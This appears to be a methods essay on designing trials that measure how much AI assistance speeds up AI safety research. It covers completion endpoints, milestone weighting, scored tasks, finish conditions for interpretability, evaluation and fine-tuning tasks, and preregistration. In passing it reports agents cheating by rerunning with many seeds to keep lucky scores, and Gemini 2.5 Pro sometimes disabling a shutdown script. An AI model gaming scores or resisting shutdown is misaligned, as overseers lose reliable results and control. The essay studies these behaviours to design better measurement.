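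Forcing agents to continue doesn't reliably help. When *PaperBench* removed the option to finish early and changed the prompts to encourage piecemeal work, o1's average score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. A researcher whose assistant says the work is complete may be tempted to agree. Trial designers should decide beforehand whether participants can hand in early, and record the hours they actually worked.

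### Endpoints that few people reach

Some trials fix both the time and the deliverable, then count how many people finish. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) used this design. In the trial, 153 novices, about half of them with access to language models, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete a workflow of five tasks. The primary endpoint was completing the three tasks that formed the core sequence. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which arm a sample came from.

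Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of people to complete the core sequence without AI and 40.4% with it. With about 75 people in each arm, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a gap that size. In the trial, 5 of 76 people (6.6%) completed it without AI and 4 of 77 (5.2%) with it. Two more completions in the AI arm would have given it the higher rate. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

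Neither arm came near 40%, so the result still shows that mid-2025 AI didn't enable most novices to complete the sequence in eight weeks. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, says that this surprised most domain experts and forecasters, and that the trial settled a disagreement about how well novices do without AI.

An endpoint that almost nobody reaches can't distinguish a tool that does nothing from one that helps moderately. Hong and colleagues calculated afterward that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also couldn't estimate a speedup, because almost nobody had a finishing time. By contrast, more than half of each arm completed one of the individual tasks, 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without. The AI arm finished it about six days sooner, according to a method that includes people who never finished.

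A trial on researchers would probably be much smaller, which would make the problem worse. With 12 tasks in each arm and a 6.6% completion rate, a given arm has a 44% chance of no completions. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots or longer trials, after their own pilot and the experts they consulted both made the tasks look easier than they were. For research tasks, a designer could first pilot the arm without AI, then lower the standard for finishing or extend the time until most people finish.

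### Milestones as partial credit

Even a careful pilot study can misjudge a task, so it helps to collect evidence that doesn't depend on anyone finishing. Hong and colleagues preregistered a milestone for each task, which was a weaker version of the success criterion. On one task, for instance, success required three good rounds in a row and the milestone required only one. The AI arm had more people reach the milestone on every task except one, where it had slightly fewer. But the milestones came fairly late in each task, so they didn't show whether someone who missed one had got halfway or had barely started.

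For a finer measure, they divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI arm was ahead on every step except the final completion of one task. A statistical model of how far people progressed estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

Twenty-one out of 22 is considerably weaker evidence than the same result from 22 separate experiments would be, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the sixth step has already passed the first five, so a few people who started well would raise the results for the whole series. Participants also chose which tasks to attempt, and some tasks opened only after others were complete. The evidence is still better than the primary endpoint could provide.

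Hong and colleagues also pooled the success rates from all five tasks, after seeing how few people had finished the core sequence. This analysis suggested that AI makes someone about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that the true ratio is above 1 was 86%. So AI probably helped a little, and probably didn't triple the chance of success. Because they chose the analysis late, it is best read as a guide for designing the next trial. A designer who expects few completions could register the same analysis in advance.

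Combining milestones into a single grade requires weights, and the weights can decide the result. Suppose a research task has three milestones. In the AI arm 90%, 60% and 20% of people reach them, and in the other arm 70%, 50% and 30% do. If the milestones are weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the AI arm scores 0.67 and the other arm 0.56. If they are weighted 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the AI arm scores 0.35 and the other arm 0.38. Giving more weight to early milestones favours the arm that starts faster, which is likely to be the AI arm. Before seeing any data, the designer needs to set the weights according to how much each result would matter to someone using the research.

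*PaperBench* took this approach to an extreme. Its rubrics split the 20 papers into 8,316 requirements, each small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes, and weighted them by importance rather than difficulty. Writing one rubric took an expert several full days, and grading one paper by hand took tens of hours. Few trials could spare that much expert time, but a short list of requirements would serve much of the same purpose.

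The milestones should be results, not activities, because researchers take different routes. "Has reproduced the refusals on a new set of prompts" is a fair milestone in both arms, while "has finished the literature review" penalizes anyone who learns by running experiments first. At least one milestone should come early enough that nearly everyone reaches it.

### Replacing completion with a score

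Anthropic's trial of automated alignment researchers avoided the question of when research is finished by giving it a number. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker AI model supplies the training labels for a stronger one. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

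PGR = (strong model's result after weak training − weak model's result) / (strong model's best possible result − weak model's result).

If the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model gets 80% with perfect labels and 70% with weak ones, the score is 0.5.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, call tasks like this "outcome-gradable". Two of the researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000. Nobody had to judge whether the research was complete, because the final score was the result.

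These figures can't give a speedup, because nobody measured how long people would have needed to reach 0.97, or whether they would ever have reached it. The work also differed. The two researchers were tuning four methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent their own and had the researchers' baseline code to start from. Choosing a score settles how results are measured, but the designer still has to fix the starting point and what participants are allowed to try.

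Chen and colleagues came closer to a fixed-score design in their follow-up on ten alignment failures. They measured how long the agents took to beat the best human idea for each failure. The average was 6.4 hours across the seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. The human researchers had up to eight hours each, but they couldn't test an idea and revise it. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also note that the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it.

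Luck is a serious problem for any design that stops timing when a score first crosses a threshold. If a method's true score is one standard deviation of measurement noise below the threshold, each run has about a 16% chance of crossing it. The chance of crossing it at least once is 50% with 4 runs and 97% with 20. AI makes runs easier to launch, so the AI arm could reach the threshold sooner without a better method.

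This has already happened with agents. When Wen and colleagues allowed unlimited submissions, an agent in an extreme case trained models with many random seeds and kept the luckiest. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours. In the follow-up, 26 of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating were reruns of the same model in the hope of a better score. METR guarded against noise by doing more than 40 reruns of every solution reported as progress, and the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. In a fixed-score trial, the experimenters should rerun the work themselves before accepting that a participant has reached the required score, ideally on test data that no participant could submit to.

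A score can also reward methods that work only on the task being scored. When Anthropic tried the agents' best method on new kinds of task, it recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. The second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding results worse. The contest organizer who reviewed the NanoGPT agents' ideas for METR would have accepted roughly 70% of them. The ideas he rejected included tricks that stopped training as soon as the model reached the target.

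Designers can catch some of this by adding conditions to the score. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The ability check could detect only losses of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. The model's ability to follow instructions fell in all ten main runs, by up to 12 points, and every run passed. Designers who use such a condition should therefore work out how large a loss it would miss.

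No added condition can supply an explanation of why a method works. Wen and colleagues worry that if agents optimize only for outcomes, science becomes "merely hill-climbing", the pursuit of a higher score by any route, though they say people can still understand the ideas their agents found. If a project aims to make a model less deceptive, the score may be most of what people want, and fixing it is a reasonable endpoint. The deliverable of an investigation into how a model decides to refuse is the explanation itself, so a trial of that work needs a description of what an adequate explanation contains.

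## What counts as finished for an interpretability study, an evaluation build and an experiment

A score can't stand in for an explanation, so the designer of a research trial often has to choose some state of the work itself as the end. There are usually several candidates, from a first idea to a write-up that someone else can rerun, and AI assistance shortens the way to each by a different amount. Three invented tasks, each meant to take one person between a few days and two weeks, will serve as examples from here on:

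- In the refusal study, a researcher gets a chat model whose weights are public and has to find out which of its internal components make it refuse harmful requests. The deliverable is a write-up with code.
- In the evaluation build, a researcher makes 50 test items that measure whether an AI agent respects its instructions while doing routine computer work. The deliverable is the items and the program that scores them.
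- In the fine-tuning experiment, a researcher tests whether a fine-tuning method makes a model less likely to agree with a user's false statements. The deliverable is a result with its analysis.

For each possible definition of "finished", it helps to ask what a hurried participant could hand in that would meet it without the work being done. This matters more when participants use AI assistants, which are good at producing things that look finished.

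### Tracing refusals: a hypothesis and a causal test

The easiest endpoint to reach in the refusal study is a written hypothesis, for example that eight attention heads in the middle layers detect harmful requests and trigger the refusal. (Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information from one word to another.) *How I Think About My Research Process*, a guide that draws on supervising more than 20 interpretability papers, divides research into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and writing up. Finding the right question is often most of the work of exploration, so there is a case for ending the task at a good hypothesis and measuring the time taken to reach it.

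A language model can write a plausible hypothesis about refusals in a minute. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tested AI agents on explaining circuits, which are groups of connected components that carry out a behaviour together. The stronger models usually proposed well-grounded hypotheses, but they often failed to validate them because they planned incomplete tests or ran into code errors. A trial that stopped timing at the hypothesis would leave out validation, the step where agents often fail.

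Interpretability tools can also produce plausible explanations where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotional situations. Several popular interpretability methods similarly give plausible results on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

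An interpretability study has a stronger finish if it includes a causal test. Researchers often start by training a simple classifier to predict, from a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), whether the model will refuse a request. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about refusal, but the model may not use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives the claim that the model does use it as an example of going beyond the evidence. In a causal test, researchers remove the components under study and check whether refusals stop, or switch them on and check whether the model refuses harmless requests.

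Even a good explanation will pass such a test only partly. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, the circuits researchers find are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. A finish condition therefore needs a numerical threshold, such as "removing the components cuts the refusal rate by at least half".

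A participant can reach that number without having explained anything. Removing enough of a model stops it refusing because it can no longer do anything sensible, so the model must still answer ordinary questions afterward. The way the trial counts refusals matters too. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that removing one group of features at a late layer changes the model's replies from "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings that the request is dangerous. A program that counts refusals by searching for "I cannot" would record a success, though the model still wasn't helping.

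An explanation can also pass a fair causal test and still be wrong. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two internal signals, x and y, is above 1.2. On harmful requests x is 2 and on harmless ones it is 0, while y is always 0, so x alone determines whether the model refuses. A third signal, z, is also 2 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, but it doesn't affect the rest of the model. A researcher proposes that the model detects harm through the combined signal v = (y + z)/√2.

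This passes every obvious check. The value of v is 1.4 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones. Adding 2 units of v to a harmless request raises y by 1.4, and the model refuses. Removing v from a harmful request leaves y at −1 and z at 1, so x + y falls to 1 and the model complies. But v plays no part in ordinary refusals. The intervention worked through y, which the model never uses on real prompts, and the researcher would have found this out by checking y on a few of them.

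*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, gives a counterexample and concludes that an intervention can succeed without revealing the model's natural computation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found several distinct directions in a model's activations that are linked to refusal, but pushing the model along any of them had nearly the same effect on whether it refused. A researcher who found one direction, tested it successfully and stopped would have an incomplete account of refusal.

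### Held-out prompts and rival explanations

Researchers find components by studying one set of prompts, so a stricter standard for finishing also requires the explanation to work on held-out prompts, which they didn't use to find it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) shows that the circuit a discovery method finds can change with a new batch of the same kind of prompts, and also when someone rephrases them. A better method substantially reduced the first problem but didn't solve the second, because differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits. Held-out prompts for the refusal study should therefore include new wordings and new subjects.

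If participants choose the held-out prompts themselves, they can test the explanation, adjust it and test again until it passes, and then the prompts are no longer held out. With an AI assistant, each round may take only minutes. The experimenters should keep the prompts from participants and run the test once, on the explanation each participant submits.

One could also require the list of components to be stable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) suggests a minimum based on the Jaccard index, which is the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The researcher draws at least 100 random resamples of the prompts, finds a circuit for each, and calls the circuit stable if the average index is above 0.8. Two circuits of 20 components each would need to share at least 18 to score above 0.8, since 18/22 is 0.82 and 17/23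 is 0.74.

Requiring participants to reach a stability index of 0.8 would be a risky finish condition. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that discovery methods can find structurally different circuits that implement the same computation, so an unstable list doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is wrong. It would be safer to have participants only report the index.

The hardest part of validation is ruling out rival explanations. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* began with evidence that one group of features controls refusals concerning dangerous content and another controls refusals concerning questions about the model itself. This evidence fits two separate refusal circuits, but it fits two detectors that feed one shared circuit equally well. To tell these apart, the paper reports removing each group at different layers. The effects were most separate at layer 20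 and stayed mostly separate up to layer 31, which favours two circuits, though by layer 31 removing one group had begun to affect the other kind of refusal.

Since anyone can always think of another rival, "rivals tried" needs a number. A designer can name two that apply to any answer before seeing it:

- A random group of components of the same size would do just as well.
- The components respond to alarming words and not to harmful requests. A researcher can test this with prompts such as "how do I kill a Python process?"

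The participant then adds one rival explanation of their own. A rival should count only if the participant ran an experiment that could have supported it, because an assistant can list ten rivals and dismiss each in a sentence.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends another check, which is to run the same analysis on a copy of the network with randomized weights. If the analysis finds equally convincing "refusal components" there, the original finding means little. The paper calls this check a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can also fit a trained network.

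Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, sum up the difficulty as "validation is not identification". A successful intervention shows what changed, but researchers need further assumptions to conclude that the proposed mechanism is the reason. Lin and Liu want papers to state whether a claim is causal, what strategy supports it and what it assumes. They also want papers to test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. They found no dedicated section on such assumptions in any of 30 papers, but two coders judged these papers only from titles, abstracts and publication details. A closer reading of ten papers found none either. Both samples were small, and Lin and Liu chose the ten by hand.

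A short section of this kind would be a useful part of the deliverable because it is easy to check whether it exists. It must have its own heading. The two coders agreed on only 57% of papers when judging whether the text disclosed its assumptions, partly because they disagreed about whether informal remarks on limitations counted.

### Reproducible write-ups and the decision to stop

The most demanding criterion for finishing the refusal study is a write-up that lets another researcher reproduce the results. *How I Think About My Research Process* says that writing up takes stronger evidence than convincing yourself, because it has to persuade a sceptical outsider, and that people often discover missing experiments while writing. If timing stops before the write-up, the trial doesn't measure that work.

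AI makes it easy to produce a fluent write-up, so someone has to run the code. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) used an automated checker to do this for interpretability projects carried out by AI agents. One report gave a correlation of 0.66, and the checker got 0.72 on the replication. Another report concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis even though the circuit's performance was −4.2%. Some code failed to run because software packages were missing, so a trial should give everyone the same computing environment and test the submitted code there. Rerunning code doesn't catch every error, because a flawed analysis can give the same wrong result each time.

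Replacing all this with an answer key, by having participants rediscover a mechanism that experts have already published, can give unreliable results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared an automated system's explanations with experts' on six circuit tasks. The system looked competitive, but closer examination showed that the expert explanations could be subjective or incomplete, and that the language model may have memorized or guessed the published findings. Researchers have written a lot about refusal, so the trial should use a model that nobody has analysed in public.

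Experimenters can also give a trial a definite finish by planting the answer. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a study in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and other researchers, who didn't know the goal, tried to extract it. But the team warns that such models are so artificial that findings about them may not generalize. The AI speedup measured in such a trial may not generalize either.

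*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also describes how the team decides when to stop its own projects. They aim to get good evidence on whether a direction is working within two weeks, and drop it if they get none. They set the length of an exploration in advance, check in when it runs out, ideally with someone outside the project, and recommend extending it no more than once. Once they have an insight, they look for a prediction they can test without relying on interpretability concepts, and they recommend stopping if they can't find one.

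In one investigation, the team wanted to know why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They read the model's reasoning and suspected that it was confused about whether to finish its maths problems or comply with the shutdown. When they clarified in the prompt that shutdown took precedence, it always complied. They had tested their hypothesis and got a clear result, so they stopped without looking inside the model.

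A two-week limit would end some good research too early. The post also describes a project on the "assistant" character of chat models that ran for a month or two without a clear goal before it found something interesting, and says that setting an objective task from the start might have led nowhere. A trial can't define a completion endpoint for work like this, so it is better off starting from a question someone has already formed.

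The best point to end the refusal study is after a prediction has been tested. The participant submits an explanation with code that runs, the experimenters test it once on held-out prompts, and the write-up reports the experiments on three rival explanations. This leaves out much that a journal reviewer might want, but a person can confirm each part.

### Building an evaluation

An evaluation build could count as finished when it has 50 items. This is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of the work done, because an AI assistant can turn one item into 50 by changing the names and numbers. The designer can also require the items to cover a list of situations, with no more than a few per situation, but the items may still not work.

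A working scorer is a better finish. Take an item that asks an agent to free up disk space without touching a folder marked off limits. A scorer that checks only whether the folder survives will run without errors, and it will pass an agent that does nothing at all. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a compact standard for tests, which is that they should fully verify that a solution works, ignore unimportant details of how it works, and withstand shortcuts. A designer can turn this into a requirement that the scorer give the right answer on four submissions for every item:

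- a correct solution, which should pass
- a correct solution that takes a different route, which should also pass
- an empty submission, which should fail
- a shortcut, such as deleting the system's logs when the task was to fix the errors in them, which should fail

The scorer should also pass these checks on a computer other than the builder's. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI evaluations, reports results on only 484 of the benchmark's 500 items, the ones Epoch AI has validated on its own systems.

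All four submissions can behave properly even when the instructions leave out something the scorer requires, because the builder knows what the item means. A human baseline can reveal the omission. Someone who didn't write the item attempts it with only the instructions an agent would get. The baseline doesn't serve its purpose if that person has seen the solutions or if the builder gives them only the easy items.

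The trial should count the hours the builder spends arranging baselines and repairing items, but not the hours other people spend attempting the items. Those attempts take most of the baseline time. Counting fifty attempts at two hours each would add 100 hours to both arms and, like any fixed amount of checking, pull the speedup towards 1.

Publication is a less reliable end point for an evaluation than merging is for code, because released evaluations have turned out to contain many faults. SWE-bench Verified was made to fix problems in an earlier benchmark. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from that benchmark, three to each problem, and kept 500. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 of those 500 that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of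 59.4%.

The faults were mostly of two kinds. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem called for a tool to read Python's type hints, and its tests failed any solution that lacked a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that wasn't in the description. One description mentioned only one of the three mathematical bugs that its tests covered.

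OpenAI audited the problems that models tended to fail, where faulty tests are most likely, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, which means at least 16% of the 500 are faulty. It was also much less likely to find tests that accept bad work. METR had maintainers review code that had passed the tests, and they would have rejected about half of it.

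OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement benchmark. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that OpenAI later found faults that also broke about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

Mathematics problems with a single right answer have had serious errors too. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported that a June revision, made after a human review, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

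So "released" is too weak a standard, and nobody could confirm "free of faults". A standard between them is "audited", which means that someone who didn't build the evaluation has examined every item, and the builder has repaired or replaced each one that failed. Auditing only a sample would save time but miss many faults. If 5 of the 50 items are faulty, a random sample of 15 has about an 85% chance of including at least one, but will include only 1.5 on average. An auditor can therefore use a sample to decide whether a full audit is necessary, but not to replace it.

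OpenAI's method also suggests a low-effort way to direct the audit, by running a strong agent on all 50 items and reading every failure. The auditor should also read some of the passes to find tests that are too lenient. AI can help with the audit if the experimenters run it the same way in both arms, but a model that misread an item while writing it may make the same mistake when checking it.

An audit at build time won't prevent faults that develop later. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of SWE-bench Verified's original fixes or the exact wording of its problems, which suggests that the models had seen them in training. Such faults affect how long an evaluation stays useful, but they shouldn't delay finishing the build.

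### Running an experiment

For the fine-tuning experiment, the researcher might train five copies of a model with the new method and five with ordinary fine-tuning, then measure how often each copy agrees with 400 false statements. The simplest rule is to call the task finished when all the training runs have ended. But a run can end without error even if a wrong setting has switched the new method off, and no one will know until they look at the results.

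Many researchers would prefer to stop an experiment when the result is clear, which saves computing power but makes false positives more likely. Suppose the method does nothing, and the researcher calls a difference clear when its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 5% of the time. A researcher who tests once has a 5% chance of a false positive. One who tests after each fifth of the data and stops at the first clear result has about a 14% chance. The chance would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, if the five tests were independent, but each test reuses the data from the earlier ones.

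The false-positive rate rises with the number of times an experimenter looks at the results. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts a calculation in which ten looks raise the rate to nearly 20%. Miller, in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, gives 26.1% for an example in which the experimenter tests after every observation.

Researchers can check their results with almost no effort when they have an AI assistant, which gives the AI arm the same false advantage that easy reruns give it in a fixed-score trial. A researcher working alone might check only five times because each analysis takes an hour, while one with an assistant can have it update the analysis after every batch of responses.

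Assistants also make it easy to try different analyses of the same data, such as leaving out some prompts or adding a control variable. If each analysis were an independent test of a useless method at the 5% significance level, a researcher who tried three would find at least one significant result 14% of the time, and one who tried 20 would find one 64% of the time. Real analyses overlap, so both percentages are too high, but the arm with assistants would still get more false positives if its researchers tried more analyses. Running many tests without correcting for their number also produced the apparent brain activity in a dead salmon in an fMRI study.

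Another drawback of "stop when the result is clear" in a trial is that if the method doesn't work, the task can finish only with a false positive.

It is better to count an experiment as finished when the researcher has completed the planned runs and analysis, whatever the result. The researcher can still check the results early if the plan includes those checks and uses a stricter significance threshold. In McPherson's example, a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten checks keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%, as long as the protocol fixes their number and timing in advance.

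This definition of finished depends on a good plan, because a very small experiment can be completed quickly without answering its question. Suppose copies trained in the same way differ from one another with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With five copies per method, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 4.4 points either side of the estimate, and with ten it is about 2.8. If a reduction of 5 points would matter, five copies may well be too few to establish whether there is one. The designer should therefore set the number of runs before anyone knows which arm of the trial the task is in.

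The plan should also include a check that the experiment could have worked. The researcher confirms from the training records that the method was switched on, and checks that the scoring program gives a high score to a model known to agree with almost everything. The experimenters can then rerun the analysis from the saved responses in a few minutes. Having a second researcher repeat the whole experiment would be stronger evidence, but it would double the computing needed and provide little information about how fast the first researcher worked.

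### Negative results and abandoned work

If only positive results count as finished, the trial measures luck as well as speed, because some methods don't work and some hypotheses are false. A negative result should count when the researcher has carried out the planned test and the test could have detected an effect.

Suppose the plan for the fine-tuning experiment defines a 5-point reduction as worth having. If the estimated reduction is 1 point, with an interval from a 2-point increase to a 4-point reduction, the researcher has answered the question by showing that the method doesn't help enough. If the interval runs from a 7-point increase to a 9-point reduction, the researcher has learned very little. The task is still finished, because the researcher did everything in the plan, but the plan was flawed.

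Negative results need more care in the refusal study, where a participant could submit a careless explanation, watch it fail on the held-out prompts and claim to be done. The task description can list the searches a participant must run before concluding that no small group of components controls refusals. The participant must also show that the same procedure finds a mechanism the experimenters planted in another model. Without that check, a negative result may only mean that the code was broken. *The Dead Salmons* also notes that removing a component sometimes changes nothing because redundant parts of the network compensate, so a negative result doesn't show that the components play no role.

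Giving up is sometimes the right decision, and a researcher who reaches it quickly has done good work. If AI helps people find out in two days instead of five that a project is hopeless, the trial should be able to record it. But running out of time or interest is not the same thing, and an assistant can write a persuasive justification for either. A decision to abandon should count as completion only when it rests on a reason that the designer listed beforehand and the participant supports it with data:

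- The model in the refusal study turns out to refuse so few of the harmful requests that there is nothing to trace.
- Pilot agents pass every item in the evaluation, or fail every item, even after one round of changes to the difficulty.
- The model in the fine-tuning experiment agrees with only 1% of false statements before any training, so no method could reduce it by 5 points.

The experimenters can verify each of these in about an hour. The analysis has to treat any other abandoned task as unfinished.

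### Recommended finishing states

| Task | Finished when | Looks finished, but isn't | Negative result that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal study | The submitted code runs, the experimenters have tested the explanation once on held-out prompts, and the write-up reports experiments on three rivals | A plausible hypothesis, or one successful intervention | The listed searches found no small group of components that controls refusals, and the same procedure found a planted mechanism |
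| Evaluation build | The scorer handles all four test submissions for every item, someone other than the builder has attempted and audited every item, and the builder has repaired or replaced those that failed | 50 items written, a scorer that runs without errors, or a public release | Pilot agents pass or fail every item, even after one round of changes |
| Fine-tuning experiment | The planned runs, checks and analysis are complete, whatever the result | A p-value below 0.05 partway through | The interval excludes any effect large enough to matter, or the behaviour was too rare to reduce |

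## Writing the finish conditions down before randomization

Two researchers who agree on the finishing state for the refusal study might still plan projects of very different sizes, such as a week studying one model or a month comparing three. If researchers settle the size after learning which arm they are in, those with AI will tend to plan more, and the trial will compare a large task with a small one. The researcher therefore needs to write down each task's size and finishing state before randomization.

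### The task statement

The procedure has five steps:

1. The researcher writes down the question, the core scope (the part of the task that both arms must complete), the deliverable and what the task excludes.
2. The researcher forecasts how many hours the task would take without AI and with it.
3. A second expert checks the statement.
4. The experimenters lock it by storing a dated copy that nobody can edit.
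5. A program randomly assigns the task to an arm.

For the refusal study, the statement might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which components of the supplied model cause it to refuse harmful requests? |
| Core scope | One model and requests in English. Find candidate components, remove them and measure refusals, and run experiments on three rival explanations |
| Deliverable | A write-up of at most six pages, with code that runs in the supplied environment |
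| Excluded | Other models, ways of getting round refusals, how training produced the components, interactive tools |
| Forecast | 48 hours without AI, 30 hours with AI |

Researchers have to set the scope before randomization because people who know their arm adjust the task to suit it, often without meaning to. Suppose the forecasts of 48 hours without AI and 30 hours with it are exactly right, so the speedup is 48 / 30 = 1.6. If researchers assigned to work without AI trim a quarter of the work, they finish in 36 hours and the measured speedup falls to 36 / 30 = 1.2.

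The list of exclusions matters most for work that AI makes quick. A researcher with an assistant can repeat the analysis on a second model in an afternoon, and may believe that this was always part of the task. Researchers can still do excluded work outside the timed task. In the fine-tuning experiment, the obvious exclusion is a second fine-tuning method.

The statement should leave the method open. It requires the researcher to remove components and measure refusals, but lets them choose how to find the components. Writing a detailed plan would mean doing part of the research before timing starts. If AI helped write the plan, the arm without AI would also start with AI's ideas, so the simplest rule is that nobody uses AI to write the statement.

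Researchers forecast hours for both arms because they don't yet know which one they will get. The forecasts must come before the coin flip so that the analysis can use them to correct for longer tasks landing in one arm by chance, as in Becker and colleagues' trial. A designer can also use the forecasts to pair tasks of similar length and assign one of each pair to each arm. Similarly, for trials with fewer than 500 participants, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends grouping participants by expertise and experience with AI, then randomizing within each group. The correction doesn't require the forecast with AI, but that forecast shows what researchers expected from the tool and may reveal that a task won't fit within the time cap.

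The second expert reads the statement without discussing it with the researcher and judges whether the text alone is enough to tell if a submission meets it. The expert also forecasts how long the task will take. If the researcher expects 48 hours and the expert expects 120, they have probably understood the task differently, and the wording needs work. Changing the wording before randomization favours neither arm, whereas an expert who knew that the task was going to the AI arm might ask for more.

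Locking can be as simple as registering the statement on a public site such as the Open Science Framework. *Principles and Guidelines* asks designers to record the web address and date, keep a version history, and log and justify any departure from the plan as it happens. Once the statement is locked, a researcher who loses interest in a task after it is assigned to the arm without AI can't withdraw it, and the analysis counts it in that arm. Locking doesn't address tasks that researchers never submit, which were the larger problem in METR's second trial.

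Nobody should be able to predict the next assignment, or researchers could hold a statement back until the arm they want comes up. Strict alternation between arms fails because it makes the next assignment predictable. The experimenters should randomize with a program that accepts only locked statements, and record its random seed and the time of each assignment.

### Scoring different goals on one scale

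A trial may include tasks as different as the refusal study, the evaluation build and the fine-tuning experiment, and the designer may want to grade them all on one scale. Clinical researchers have the same problem when patients have different goals. *A systematic review to investigate the measurement properties of goal attainment scaling* (Gaasterland, Jansen-van der Weide and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Trials often measured how far a boy could walk in six minutes, which doesn't work for boys who already depend on a wheelchair.

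Goal attainment scaling scores patients with different goals on the same scale. Kiresuk and Sherman introduced it in 1968 to evaluate mental health services. Before treatment, the patient and clinician choose the goals and describe five possible results for each. A score of 0 is the expected result, −1 and +1 are less and more than expected, −2 is the worst result they think likely, and +2 is the best they can imagine. They must describe 0 and at least two other levels precisely enough for an independent observer to score the patient's result. They can also weight the goals by importance. After treatment, an assessor scores each goal. In a randomized trial, the assessor should not know which arm the patient was in.

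"Expected" is ambiguous in a trial of AI assistance, because the researcher writes the levels without knowing whether AI will be available. The designer can define 0 as the result a competent researcher would reach without AI in the forecast time. The refusal study might then have three goals:

| Level | Refusals on held-out prompts after removing the components | Rival explanations | Reproducibility |
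|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Fall by less than 30% | None tested | The code doesn't run |
| −1 | Fall by 30% to 49% | One or two tested | The code runs, but some reported numbers don't match |
| 0 | Fall by 50% to 69% | Three tested | The code reproduces every reported number |
| +1 | Fall by 70% to 89% | Four tested | An outside researcher also reproduces them without asking the author for help |
| +2 | Fall by 90% or more | Five or more tested | The outside researcher also gets the main result from the write-up alone, without the code |

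The scores combine into a single number:

T = 50 + 10Σwx / √((1 − ρ)Σw² + ρ(Σw)²),

where x is the score on a goal, w is the goal's weight, and ρ is the correlation between scores on different goals, which Kiresuk and Sherman set at 0.3. Suppose a participant's components cut refusals by 75%, the write-up reports tests of four rivals, and the code reproduces every number, but the outside researcher had to ask for help. The scores are +1, +1 and 0. With equal weights of 1, Σwx is 2, Σw² is 3 and (Σw)² is 9, so

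T = 50 + 20 / √(0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9) = 50 + 20 / √4.8 ≈ 59.1.

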